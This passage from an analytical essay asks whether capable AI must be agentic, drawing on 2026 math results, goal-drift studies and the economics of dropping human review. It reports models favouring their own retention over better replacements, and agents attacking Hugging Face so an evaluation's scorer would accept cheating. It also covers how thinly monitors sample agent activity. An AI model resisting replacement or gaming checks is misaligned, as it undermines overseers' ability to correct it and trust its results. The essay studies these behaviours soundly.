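In the discussion of the post, one reader objected that people could ask for a limited result and tell the tool to stop afterwards, so an agent that kept working would violate the instruction. Someone replied that a tool can stop calculating as soon as it has suggested a plan, but the plan can still be to build an agent. Another participant described a machine with two modules that is asked to solve a problem as cheaply as possible. It sells the module it doesn't need for this problem, although its owner will need that module tomorrow. A limited task can thus have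 lasting effects if the instructions don't rule them out.

But the argument applies only to tools that search through open-ended plans, including plans for their own software. The program that looks for the weakest effective concentration can return only a number from 1 to 1,024, so it can't recommend a plan. A system that returns proofs is nearly as limited. Developers could also exclude plans that give an AI more control, though they might not recognise every such plan.

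Armstrong also assumes that an agent would carry out the plan better than people following the tool's advice, which is what Gwern and Soares are trying to establish. If a tool without agency can find the best plan for almost any goal, then solving the problem didn't require agency. Armstrong's argument is better evidence that people would have trouble keeping a capable AI as just a tool.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

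Mathematics is a good place to test whether solving hard problems requires agency, because a correct proof counts as success whatever happens in the rest of the world. In 2026, AI systems used very different methods to prove results that mathematicians had sought for decades.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long asked whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September, an OpenAI system proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's own account of the work:

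1. On 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two of the famous Millennium Prize problems had been solved, staff set an internal model to work on all the remaining ones and a few other problems.
2. They divided the agents into groups. The agents in each group could send each other messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite.
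3. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new result.
4. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful findings of each group, and passed these on in new prompts.
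5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the solution on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took a further 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify proofs.

While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (word fragments). Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

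On its face, this supports Gwern and Soares. The agents chose which calculations to run, dealt with failed approaches and kept working towards the same result for more than three days. The system that found the proof was clearly an agent in the software engineer's sense.

But people guided much of the work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but notes that OpenAI's mathematicians directed them. Staff chose the problems, decided which one deserved more agents, and passed ideas between groups. A system with the broad goal of advancing mathematics would make these decisions itself. The agents had a narrower task, which didn't require them to change anything outside their computers.

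The number of agents doesn't show that teamwork was necessary either. If one agent working alone had a 0.03% chance of finding the proof, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 10,000 agents working independently would find it. The successful group did receive findings from the other groups, so cooperation probably helped. But OpenAI changed several things during the work, including the prompts, the number of agents and the model, which it was still training. To measure what cooperation contributed, researchers would have to give the same model and amount of computation to agents that couldn't communicate.

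### One prompt per problem

A month later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 mathematical problems. Most of them came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that this corresponds to 1 to 20 million tokens per result. By that estimate, the Navier–Stokes work used 6,500 to 130,000 times as many. But averaged over 10,000 agents, it used about 13 million tokens per agent, which is within the range for a single October result.

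| | Navier–Stokes | Typical October result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 10,000 in the successful group | One |
| Prompts | Several versions of the problem, then follow-ups with earlier findings | One |
| Output | About 130 billion tokens | Roughly 1 to 20 million tokens |
| Who chose the problem | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI's staff |

The October results are strong evidence that many open problems can be solved without a team of agents or people who intervene along the way. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, and most of the others are general proofs, so the results didn't come mainly from searching for a single odd case.

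The single prompts are limited evidence, though. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on roughly one in eleven. That rate is workable in mathematics because a failed attempt does no harm and a computer can check a formal proof. If a system developed a useful drug in one attempt out of eleven, people would have to find out safely which attempt had succeeded.

Some results also relied on others in the release. For example, the proof that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions depends on two of them. If separate runs produced these papers, a person or program must have passed the results between them. Mistakes can spread in the same way. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how a sign error in one manuscript also invalidated two that built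 on it.

One of the most important October results did not come from the single-prompt method. It is a proof that the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region that mathematicians had never been able to exclude. OpenAI states that this proof did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing. The biggest problems may therefore still have required more than one agent and one prompt, although more computing power is not the same as more agency.

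### What a single prompt leaves inside the model

Given a single prompt, a model can spend the equivalent of three hours of computing trying an approach, finding a gap, going back and trying another. This is adaptive search, like the search for the weakest effective concentration but in a vastly larger space. If the model keeps returning to the same theorem after each failure, it also wants a proof in Soares's sense. We can infer little from this about whether it would care what people do with the proof, or resist being switched off before finishing.

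OpenAI's models needed less human help to produce research-level mathematics as 2026 went on. In February, OpenAI reported on its attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research problems with unpublished answers. It expected at least five of its proofs to be correct, but its staff had interacted with the models manually. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes the company's later switch to a simple prompting strategy. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that the tokens needed to find ten new results cost roughly $2,000 in total, though people still helped the model turn its arguments into manuscripts.

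Some of the remaining help was in the prompts. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of one successful prompt was meant to get the model "to actually put in the effort needed". Such a prompt can partly substitute for a scaffold. It can include an advance instruction to keep going when an approach fails, but it can't react to what the model does.

A system can remain just as agentic when its scaffold gets simpler, because the model may take over decisions the scaffold used to make. If a program outside the model decides when to try again, developers can read that program and change it. A model that makes this decision itself needs less scaffolding, but developers can't easily inspect how it decides. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicted that control would move into models in this way. A system with a short prompt may therefore have more hidden agency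 than a team of simple agents under close direction.

How the model learned to persist is harder to establish. In its account of the Navier–Stokes work, OpenAI says that training began on 28 August and continued during the project, but not what kind of training it was. The October announcement links its "internal frontier model" to that account, so both sets of results probably came from the same line of models.

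In 2025, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, without internet access or other tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the reinforcement learning system behind it also helped train ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. A model that appears only to answer questions can therefore share much of its training with one that acts. The 2026 model may also have learned by reinforcement learning, in which case its proofs are not evidence that prediction alone is enough to solve hard problems.

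Researchers could test this with two versions of the same model, one with only pretraining and one also trained with reinforcement learning. An ordinary search program would sample many possible next steps from the first version, check them in Lean and continue from the promising ones. The second version would work from a single prompt. If both solved about the same problems with the same computing power, hard mathematics would need adaptive search but no training towards goals. If only the second version succeeded, reinforcement learning would have added something that prediction and simple search could not provide.

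## Does training make capable models more goal-directed?

OpenAI's mathematical models kept returning to a theorem until they had a proof. They probably learned much of this persistence in training, though it could be a habit of reasoning rather than a goal. Bengio describes four ways training could give a model goals that its developers never wrote down. One is imitation, which happens in pretraining, and the other three happen in reinforcement learning.

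| Route | What training makes more likely | What a model might acquire |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The words a human writer would have produced | The aims of the people it imitates, including survival |
| Checkable problems | Reasoning that ends in an answer a program accepts | Persistence, or an aim of satisfying the checker |
| Multi-step tasks with tools | Sequences of actions that complete the task | Aims that help with most tasks, such as staying in operation |
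| Human approval | Answers that people, or models trained to predict their ratings, score highly | An aim of pleasing people, even with false answers |

Training on checkable problems suits tasks where a program can recognise a right answer but people can't easily demonstrate how to reach it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the model tries its own approach, the program grades only the outcome, and training makes successful approaches more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this with training on human approval, in which a second model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and its predictions become the reward. The model DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason at length from rewards for correct and properly formatted answers, without any human preference data.

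According to Bengio, a trained system keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming, and it chooses actions by computing their effects. Persisting without reward is equally typical of habits. Overtrained mice, for example, keep pressing a lever after the rewards stop. The claim that the system computes effects is much stronger, and reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee it, because training makes a rewarded output more likely whether the network reached it by predicting consequences or by recognising a familiar kind of problem.

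Bengio offers all this as hypotheses. The evidence is cases of models misbehaving, and much of that behavior could have arisen by more than one route. Flattery is the easiest to trace, since people often prefer text that tells them what they want to hear, and training on their approval rewards it directly. Self-preservation is harder to trace because staying in operation helps with almost any task, so a model might learn it from completing tasks, but it might also learn it from human writing, where survival is a constant theme. Researchers have to compare models whose training differs to find out which route matters.

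### Where self-preservation comes from

Training a model only to imitate examples can make it argue for self-preservation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on single question-and-answer exchanges. One answer said that the model was not biologically alive, but that shutting it down would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. Another model then questioned the trained models for up to eight turns in each of 36 scenarios, and a judge model scored the conversations for self-preservation. The effect was strongest when the training answers had given the model a personal stake in continuing, and weaker when they recommended continuing for purely operational reasons. But the researchers chose the examples to produce this behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show where self-preservation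 in ordinary models comes from.

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) attributes models' self-preservation language to the influence of human writing about survival. Longer prompts produced more of this language in 10 of 12 models, and more restrictive prompts suppressed it in most. Role-play would produce this pattern, but a real goal might also become more visible in a longer exchange.

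Researchers at Palisade, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, suggest instead that self-preservation comes partly from reinforcement learning on mathematics and code (*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, 2026). If so, models with more of that training should protect themselves more.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested 23 models for self-preservation through their recommendations rather than by asking whether they wanted to survive. Each model read 1,000 comparisons between an installed AI system and a proposed replacement that scored up to 5 percentage points better on average. It judged every case twice, once as the installed system and once as the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which the model recommended keeping the installed system when it had that role,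 but switching when it was the replacement. A model that judged only by the scores would have a rate near zero.

Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. The lowest was 3.5%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the highest was 77.7%, for a version of Grok 4 that doesn't reason before answering. More capable models did not have clearly higher or lower rates. The correlation between the rates and the models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, is about −0.2, which could easily be chance with 23 models.

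Two versions of Qwen3-30B came from the same pretrained model, but developers used reinforcement learning to teach only one of them to reason. The reasoning version had a much lower rate, the opposite of what Palisade's suggestion predicts. But two other models showed similar differences when only the amount of reasoning changed.

| Model | Rate with little or no reasoning | Rate with more reasoning | Did the training differ? |
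|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 76.6% | 33.2% | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% | 41.6% | No |
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 37.9% | No |

Reasoning at the time of the decision could therefore account for the whole difference in Qwen3-30B, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether reinforcement learning added or removed a goal.

Reasoning may also help a model notice that it is being tested. When the prompt announced an evaluation, the rate for the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B fell from 33.2% to 19.7%, while the other version's rate barely changed. The drop is uncertain because the reasoning version's rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 15 points.

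The test measures favouritism towards an assigned role, which is not necessarily a wish to survive. A model that argued for whichever role it was given would also score high. However, the worst-scoring models showed this bias mostly as the installed system. As the replacement, they mostly reached the same verdicts as they did as a neutral judge. A low rate of favouritism can also be misleading. In a separate test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement in 51% to 100% of trials, depending on the challenger, even though some challengers had lower benchmark scores.

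### Skills that models don't use

Burnell and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. A model may be good at something and still not do it when a goal calls for it.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI used their skills on tasks with three to five virtual blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The heights weren't given, and each measurement was typically off by 10%. Averaging repeated measurements divides the typical error by the square root of the number of measurements, so for an 8-centimetre block it falls from 0.8 centimetres with one measurement to 0.2 with sixteen.

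The researchers also had each model measure a block as its only task. From its accuracy there, they simulated how tall a tower it would build if it made full use of its measuring skill. The score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of the model's skills − random result)

Suppose there are four blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the best pair makes 17. If a model's measuring skill should get it to 16.8 but it reaches only 16.2, it has gained 1.2 centimetres over the random average out of an expected 1.8, so its score is 0.67. A model that measured badly could score 1 with a lower tower, provided the tower was as tall as its skill allowed.

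Most models scored below 1 on this task. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step towards building a tower than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. Encouragement in the prompt narrowed the gap somewhat but didn't close it.

The models' goal-directedness ranking was similar across the four main tasks and differed from their ranking by skill. GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower. More capable models were therefore not always more inclined to use their capability for a goal.

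However, the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, and stopping early would have served that goal instead. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which kept making up the results of their own measurements, so the scores don't describe the kind of model now used for the hardest tasks.

More recent models also leave work unfinished in a sense. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reports that none of six models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The models might have skill without flexible control, like a bird that can open difficult lids but is slow to change its choice when the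 rewarded option switches.

### Keeping to a goal over time

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether four models would keep to a goal while managing a simulated investment fund. Each model had instructions to pursue one goal, such as minimising emissions, and received news and emails that encouraged another, such as profit, without ordering the model to pursue it. If a model put 80% of its budget into stocks that suited its assigned goal without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2.

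When the instructions only stated a profit goal, final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. More emphatic instructions reduced drift sharply. Models had more trouble when they first had to pursue profit as a means to an end and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after more than 90,000 tokens of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Models failed more by keeping unsuitable stocks than by buying new unsuitable ones.

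The drift seems to come from models imitating the record of their own behaviour. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most drift scores were much lower, so length was not the main cause. When they kept that phase but replaced the model's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This looks more like a habit than a competing goal, but most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

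Newer models stick to an assigned goal better than older ones. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) found almost no drift in GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other recent models after 30 steps under pressure. But several of them drifted when they took over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already strayed from its goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this.

Menon and colleagues also ran a test that resembles reversal learning. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to switch. Claude with extended reasoning mostly switched, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. Failing to switch doesn't always mean poor control, because the researchers didn't announce the change and the record of earlier steps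 showed the model pursuing profit throughout.

Developers have apparently made models better at keeping to goals that people give them. It is unclear which part of training did this, because newer models differ from older ones in several ways. The simulations also provide little evidence about whether a model has goals of its own, since the researchers wrote every goal into the prompt and could replace it by editing a sentence.

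### Do errors become more coherent?

If training gave models strong goals that their developers didn't want, their errors should tend in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, among other tasks. They generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question and split the error into two parts:

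error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and approaches 1 if its failures are scattered.

Errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. This was true even among attempts at the same question, where longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones. On easy questions, errors were more coherent in larger Qwen3 models, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget usually reduced incoherence slightly. Averaging several answers reduced it more, because variance is inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged.

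In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. The researchers therefore expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

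That conclusion depends partly on how they measure incoherence. Consider a single software test that a model's code passes with probability *p*. The error is 1 − *p*, which splits into a squared bias of (1 − *p*)² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is *p*. If a model's pass rate rises from 20% to 90%, its incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Higher incoherence can therefore mean that a model has become able to do a task but not yet reliably, whatever its goals.

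Consistent errors, or high bias, don't prove that a model has a wrong goal, because a consistent false belief would also produce them. Measuring bias requires a known right answer, so the method can't detect a goal that appears only when a model decides for itself what to do. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives fitted their tasks well. They worry that consistent errors will dominate as models improve if the objective is badly specified.

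An incident in July 2026 suggests that this worry is justified. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents coordinated a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains in a summary with the same title that the agents were trying to get the scoring program for a cybersecurity evaluation to accept cheating, which nobody had asked them to do.

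Random errors would not have kept many agents working towards the same end for days. But training on checkable tasks rewards passing scores, so a habit of satisfying checkers would explain the behaviour as well as a represented goal would. The agents also shared a message board, so one agent's aim may have spread to others, much as GPT-4o mini's drift spread to the models that took over its fund.

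### Goals, habits, roles and unclear instructions

Such behaviour has four main explanations. The model may have acquired a goal, learned a habit that resembles one, or played a role it knows from human writing. Or its instructions may have been unclear or rewarded the wrong thing. In their simplest forms, these explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | If the outcome becomes worthless and the model gets no feedback | If a copy without the training only reads about it | If the instructions become clearer |
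|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired goal | The behaviour stops | The copy doesn't show the behaviour | The behaviour may continue |
| Habit | The behaviour continues | The copy doesn't show the behaviour | The behaviour may continue |
| Role-play | The model does what the character would do | The copy shows the behaviour | The behaviour changes if the role does |
| Unclear instructions | The behaviour depends on what the instructions imply | The copy shows the behaviour if it gets the same instructions | The behaviour stops |

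Unclear instructions explain some results. In the investment simulation, GPT-5-mini struggled to keep perfectly to its goal until Menon and colleagues stated that it had to use the entire budget, including stocks it already held. Migliarini and colleagues note that critics of another experiment, in which models resisted shutdown, attributed the resistance to conflicting instructions. In their own test, an explicit instruction to accept replacement cut the self-preservation rate of Qwen3-30B's reasoning version to 3.2%. The other version's rate fell from 76.6% to 32.1%, so unclear instructions explain its behavior less fully.

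Role-play is harder to rule out. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) discuss an experiment in which GPT-4 scored as more anxious after reading about a traumatic event and less anxious after a relaxation text. They asked three models from other developers what a person who had read the same texts would score. All three predicted both changes, so GPT-4 may only have continued a familiar kind of story. Schulz and Scheuber also reviewed 43 studies of machine states, and none of those on text-trained models had tested and excluded this possibility.

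*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment similar to a devaluation test. GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, moved through simple mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in all 100 attempts. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model fetched it in 17% of attempts. So its behaviour mostly depended on whether the key was useful, but 75% of its wrong moves still went towards the key.

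The model's remaining attraction to the key resembles a habit. But the researchers had not first trained it to collect keys in these mazes, so the attraction may come from the many stories and games in which keys matter. They also found a rough map of the maze and information about the model's next moves in its internal activity, and its actions broadly matched this information. This is some evidence that the model represents an outcome, although reading information out of a network doesn't show that the network uses it to choose actions.

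Schulz and Scheuber propose a proper devaluation test for AI agents:

1. Train two identical copies of an agent to earn different outcomes by responding to different cues. Train one copy briefly and the other at length.
2. Make one outcome worthless in a separate phase, either by setting its reward to zero without comment or by telling the agent.
3. Let both copies respond again without feedback.
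4. Give the training history in words to a third copy that never went through the training, and test it in the same way.

A goal-directed agent would stop making the response that earns the worthless outcome. If only the copy with long training continued, and it could still identify which response earned which outcome, habit would be the better explanation. If the copy that only read the history behaved like the trained ones, the result might come from patterns learned from similar stories. Researchers would first have to check that this copy can use written descriptions on some other task. For the second step, it would be better to set the reward to zero without comment, since that gives the model no story to continue.

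Researchers could test whether a model is playing a role by switching off an internal feature they had linked to the character and checking whether the behaviour remained. They could also score the model's choices without relying on its explanations. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026), the model picks one of six actions, and the researchers choose the expected action in advance and hide it from the model. The model's choice should change when the decisive fact changes and stay the same when only irrelevant details change.

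An agent can pass a devaluation test without planning. As *Predictive representations* (2024) explains, it could store a map of which states usually follow each choice and combine it with the current value of those states. Such an agent is goal-directed by the definition used here, but less flexible than a planner. Researchers could tell the two apart by changing which response leads to which outcome. A planner could adjust as soon as it learned of the change, while an agent using a stored map would rely on outdated predictions until it had experienced the new sequence.

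Researchers could run the whole series on one pretrained model and on copies of it that had each been trained with a different kind of reinforcement learning. Schulz and Scheuber used matched copies in an earlier experiment, with 16 pairs of a small language model. Both copies in a pair performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in every pair, which would happen by chance about once in 65,000 times. Experience of control had a lasting effect on these models, but the researchers didn't test whether a copy that only read about the training would have improved as well.

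## Does competition push developers towards agents?

Even if researchers learned to train a capable model without goals, companies would still have to choose to build and sell one. Gwern doubts they would, because customers mostly want results, not advice. People who ask a map application for directions would rather be driven there, and traders would rather have the profit than excellent advice about a price that will change within microseconds. Gwern therefore expects people to choose agents over tools even if the agents are no more intelligent, as long as they are not considerably worse.

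*From AGI to ASI* adds that human feedback is slow and expensive, both in training and when people supervise a finished system, so developers save money by using less of it. An agent that gets fewer corrections has to rely more on the objectives it has learned, which makes any flaw in them more dangerous.

### When people become the slow step

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, speeding up one step of a process can never save more than the time that step takes. Suppose a job takes 8 hours of work and 2 hours of review. If an AI system cuts the work to 6 minutes, the job still takes 2.1 hours, so it is only 4.8 times as fast as before. Removing the review as well would make it 100 times as fast.

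| Time for the work | Total time with review | Speed-up with review | Speed-up without review | Gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 10 hours | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 times |
| 4 hours | 6 hours | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.5 times |
| 1 hour | 3 hours | 3.3 | 10 | 3 times |
| 6 minutes | 2.1 hours | 4.8 | 100 | 21 times |

Suppose a task takes a person eight hours and reviewing the work takes another two. Dropping the review makes the whole job 1.25 times as fast. If an AI system does the same task in six minutes and the review still takes two hours, dropping the review makes the job 21 times as fast. So as systems get better and work faster, a company gains more by removing the reviewer.

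The reviewer also accounts for a growing share of the cost as computing gets cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four every year. At that rate, if the computing and the reviewer each cost $200 today, in three years the computing will cost about $3 and the reviewer will account for 98% of the bill.

Companies have options between full review and none. If people check one job in ten, the average job takes 0.3 hours, which is 33 times as fast as before. If people check every job, but software helps them finish each review in half an hour, a job takes 0.6 hours, about 17 times as fast.

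Gwern gives examples from fields where people already limit a system's performance. If a person causes half the delay in a high-speed trading system, speeding up everything else can at most double its pace. In "advanced chess", people and programs play as teams. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. A person reviewing a program's choices can therefore make the result worse. This is easier to see in chess, where each game is soon decided, than in drug development, where it may take years to find out whether a reviewer was right to overrule the software.

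However, removing people from a process is different from giving a system goals. A simple program could order every molecule that scores above a threshold without asking anyone. In Dung's terms, it would have more efficacy than a program that only displays the scores, but it would be hardly more goal-directed, and it could not adapt if the supplier closed. Competition favours goal-directed systems mainly for long jobs with many surprises, where a fixed program would keep failing.

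### How much Anthropic delegates

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase before it launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80%.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, before selling shares to the public. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports that, according to an amended version, Claude's share of code contributions in September was above 90%. Part of the increase since May might reflect a change in counting method, because the May figure included only code that Anthropic could trace to Claude.

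The amended filing also states that engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic had warned about an earlier figure of this kind that lines of code overstate productivity, but they do indicate how much there is to review. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need more than 45 hours a day to get through all of it at the same pace.

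Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and a Claude model now checks every proposed change before it enters the codebase. In a retrospective test, this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the automated review is a useful addition to human review, but catching only a third would make it a poor substitute.

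Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers research as well as code. According to a report on it by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but did none of the work with full autonomy. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised.

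These percentages are estimates based on about 15,000 tasks from the company's internal records. Claude models investigated how staff did the tasks and rated how much AI contributed, so the estimates would be too high if the models tended to overrate their own role.

The same report shows how little of the agents' activity people see. In August, the agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Another monitor flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which about 50 go to a person. This resembles the option of checking one job in ten, but the sample is far smaller and software selects it, so the arrangement's safety depends on how well the monitor picks those 50.

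### How much other people delegate

There is less data on everyone else. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that 57% of Claude's use in an early study was collaborative, while in the other 43% Claude performed the task directly. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the distinction subtle. The figures come from the month Claude Code launched, so they mostly describe chatbot use.

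Programmers have since delegated more work to agents. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and reports that users now average 20 hours a week with the tool. The share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Hours of use don't measure how carefully people check the results, though.

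Other office work may involve much less delegation. Employers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each employee who uses Claude through a company subscription for anything but coding, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). An agent that works for hours uses far more computing than a short conversation, so this figure suggests that few of these employees hand over long tasks. The evidence is indirect, because spending doesn't show what people use the model for.

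Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They note that the first popular AI products produced things people could check in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code. In their economic model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling with the price of computing, while the cost of checking it depends on human time and barely falls. As agents take on longer tasks, companies have a growing incentive to use unchecked work, because they receive the gains while others bear part of the losses. This is a theoretical prediction, but Anthropic's experience with code review fits its first half.

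### Software that nobody wants to act

Critics of Gwern point out that most software still does nothing until someone uses it. For example, no program that revises budgets unprompted has driven spreadsheets from the market. People often use a spreadsheet to work out what they want, and a program can't do that for them by acting sooner.

Trading programs act without approval because waiting for it would be too slow. But their owners want them to pursue only the owners' aims, within strict limits, because a program with aims of its own might lose money or break the law. This is a good argument against the idea that the market always rewards more agency. Even so, a system could acquire instrumental goals while pursuing exactly the aim its owner set.

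Specialised predictors are also valuable without taking actions. A biologist can use a protein structure predicted by AlphaFold in many experiments, and would gain little from having AlphaFold choose one of them. However, an agent can use AlphaFold as easily as a biologist can, so demand for predictors could continue while the agents that use them become more common.

### When review is worth paying for

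In a January 2026 report on how people use Claude, Anthropic found that the model's success rate fell as tasks got longer. An unnoticed error can also waste the most work on long tasks, so a company has to consider more than speed.

Suppose a review costs $200 and catches 80% of serious errors, and 1% of jobs contain one. The review then prevents an average loss of 0.8 × 0.01 × the cost of an error. It pays for itself if an error costs more than $25,000. The threshold changes if the assumptions do:

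| Situation | Review pays if a serious error costs more than |
|---|---|
| 1% of jobs contain an error and the company bears the whole loss | $25,000 |
| Only 0.1% of jobs contain an error | $250,000 |
| The company bears a tenth of the loss | $250,000 |
| The reviewer catches only 20% of errors | $100,000 |

In this example, a company that can pass 90% of the loss on to others has as little reason to review as it would if the system were ten times as reliable. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend liability rules that make companies pay for the harm their agents cause. This should work well for ordinary losses. But no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, so liability gives too little protection against the worst outcomes.

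The situation in the last row of the table may become more common. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that extended use of AI erodes the skills people need to oversee it. Catalini and colleagues expect a related problem when AI takes over junior employees' work, because people become expert reviewers by doing that work. A company could then truthfully report that its reviewers catch little, even though its own use of AI is the reason. Having one AI system check another may not help enough, since both can miss the same errors.

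### How rules can slow the adoption of agents

Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow or stop the adoption of agents, and claims only that the pressure to adopt them will always exist. That pressure can also weaken. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that a large accident, or a believable near miss, could change public opinion and the law enough to stop developers from doing things that remain profitable. It cites research in which people supported regulating AI even when told this might delay its benefits. It also describes proposed and emerging laws that would require developers of the most powerful general models to pass evaluations and report incidents. Such laws could keep a particular model off the market, but companies could still sell any agent that passed.

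### What would keep developers to tools

Two hypothetical rival companies each choose between selling tools and selling agents. The table shows one company's quarterly profit in made-up units.

| | Rival sells tools | Rival sells agents |
|---|---|---|
| Company sells tools | 10 | 4 |
| Company sells agents | 14 | 7 |

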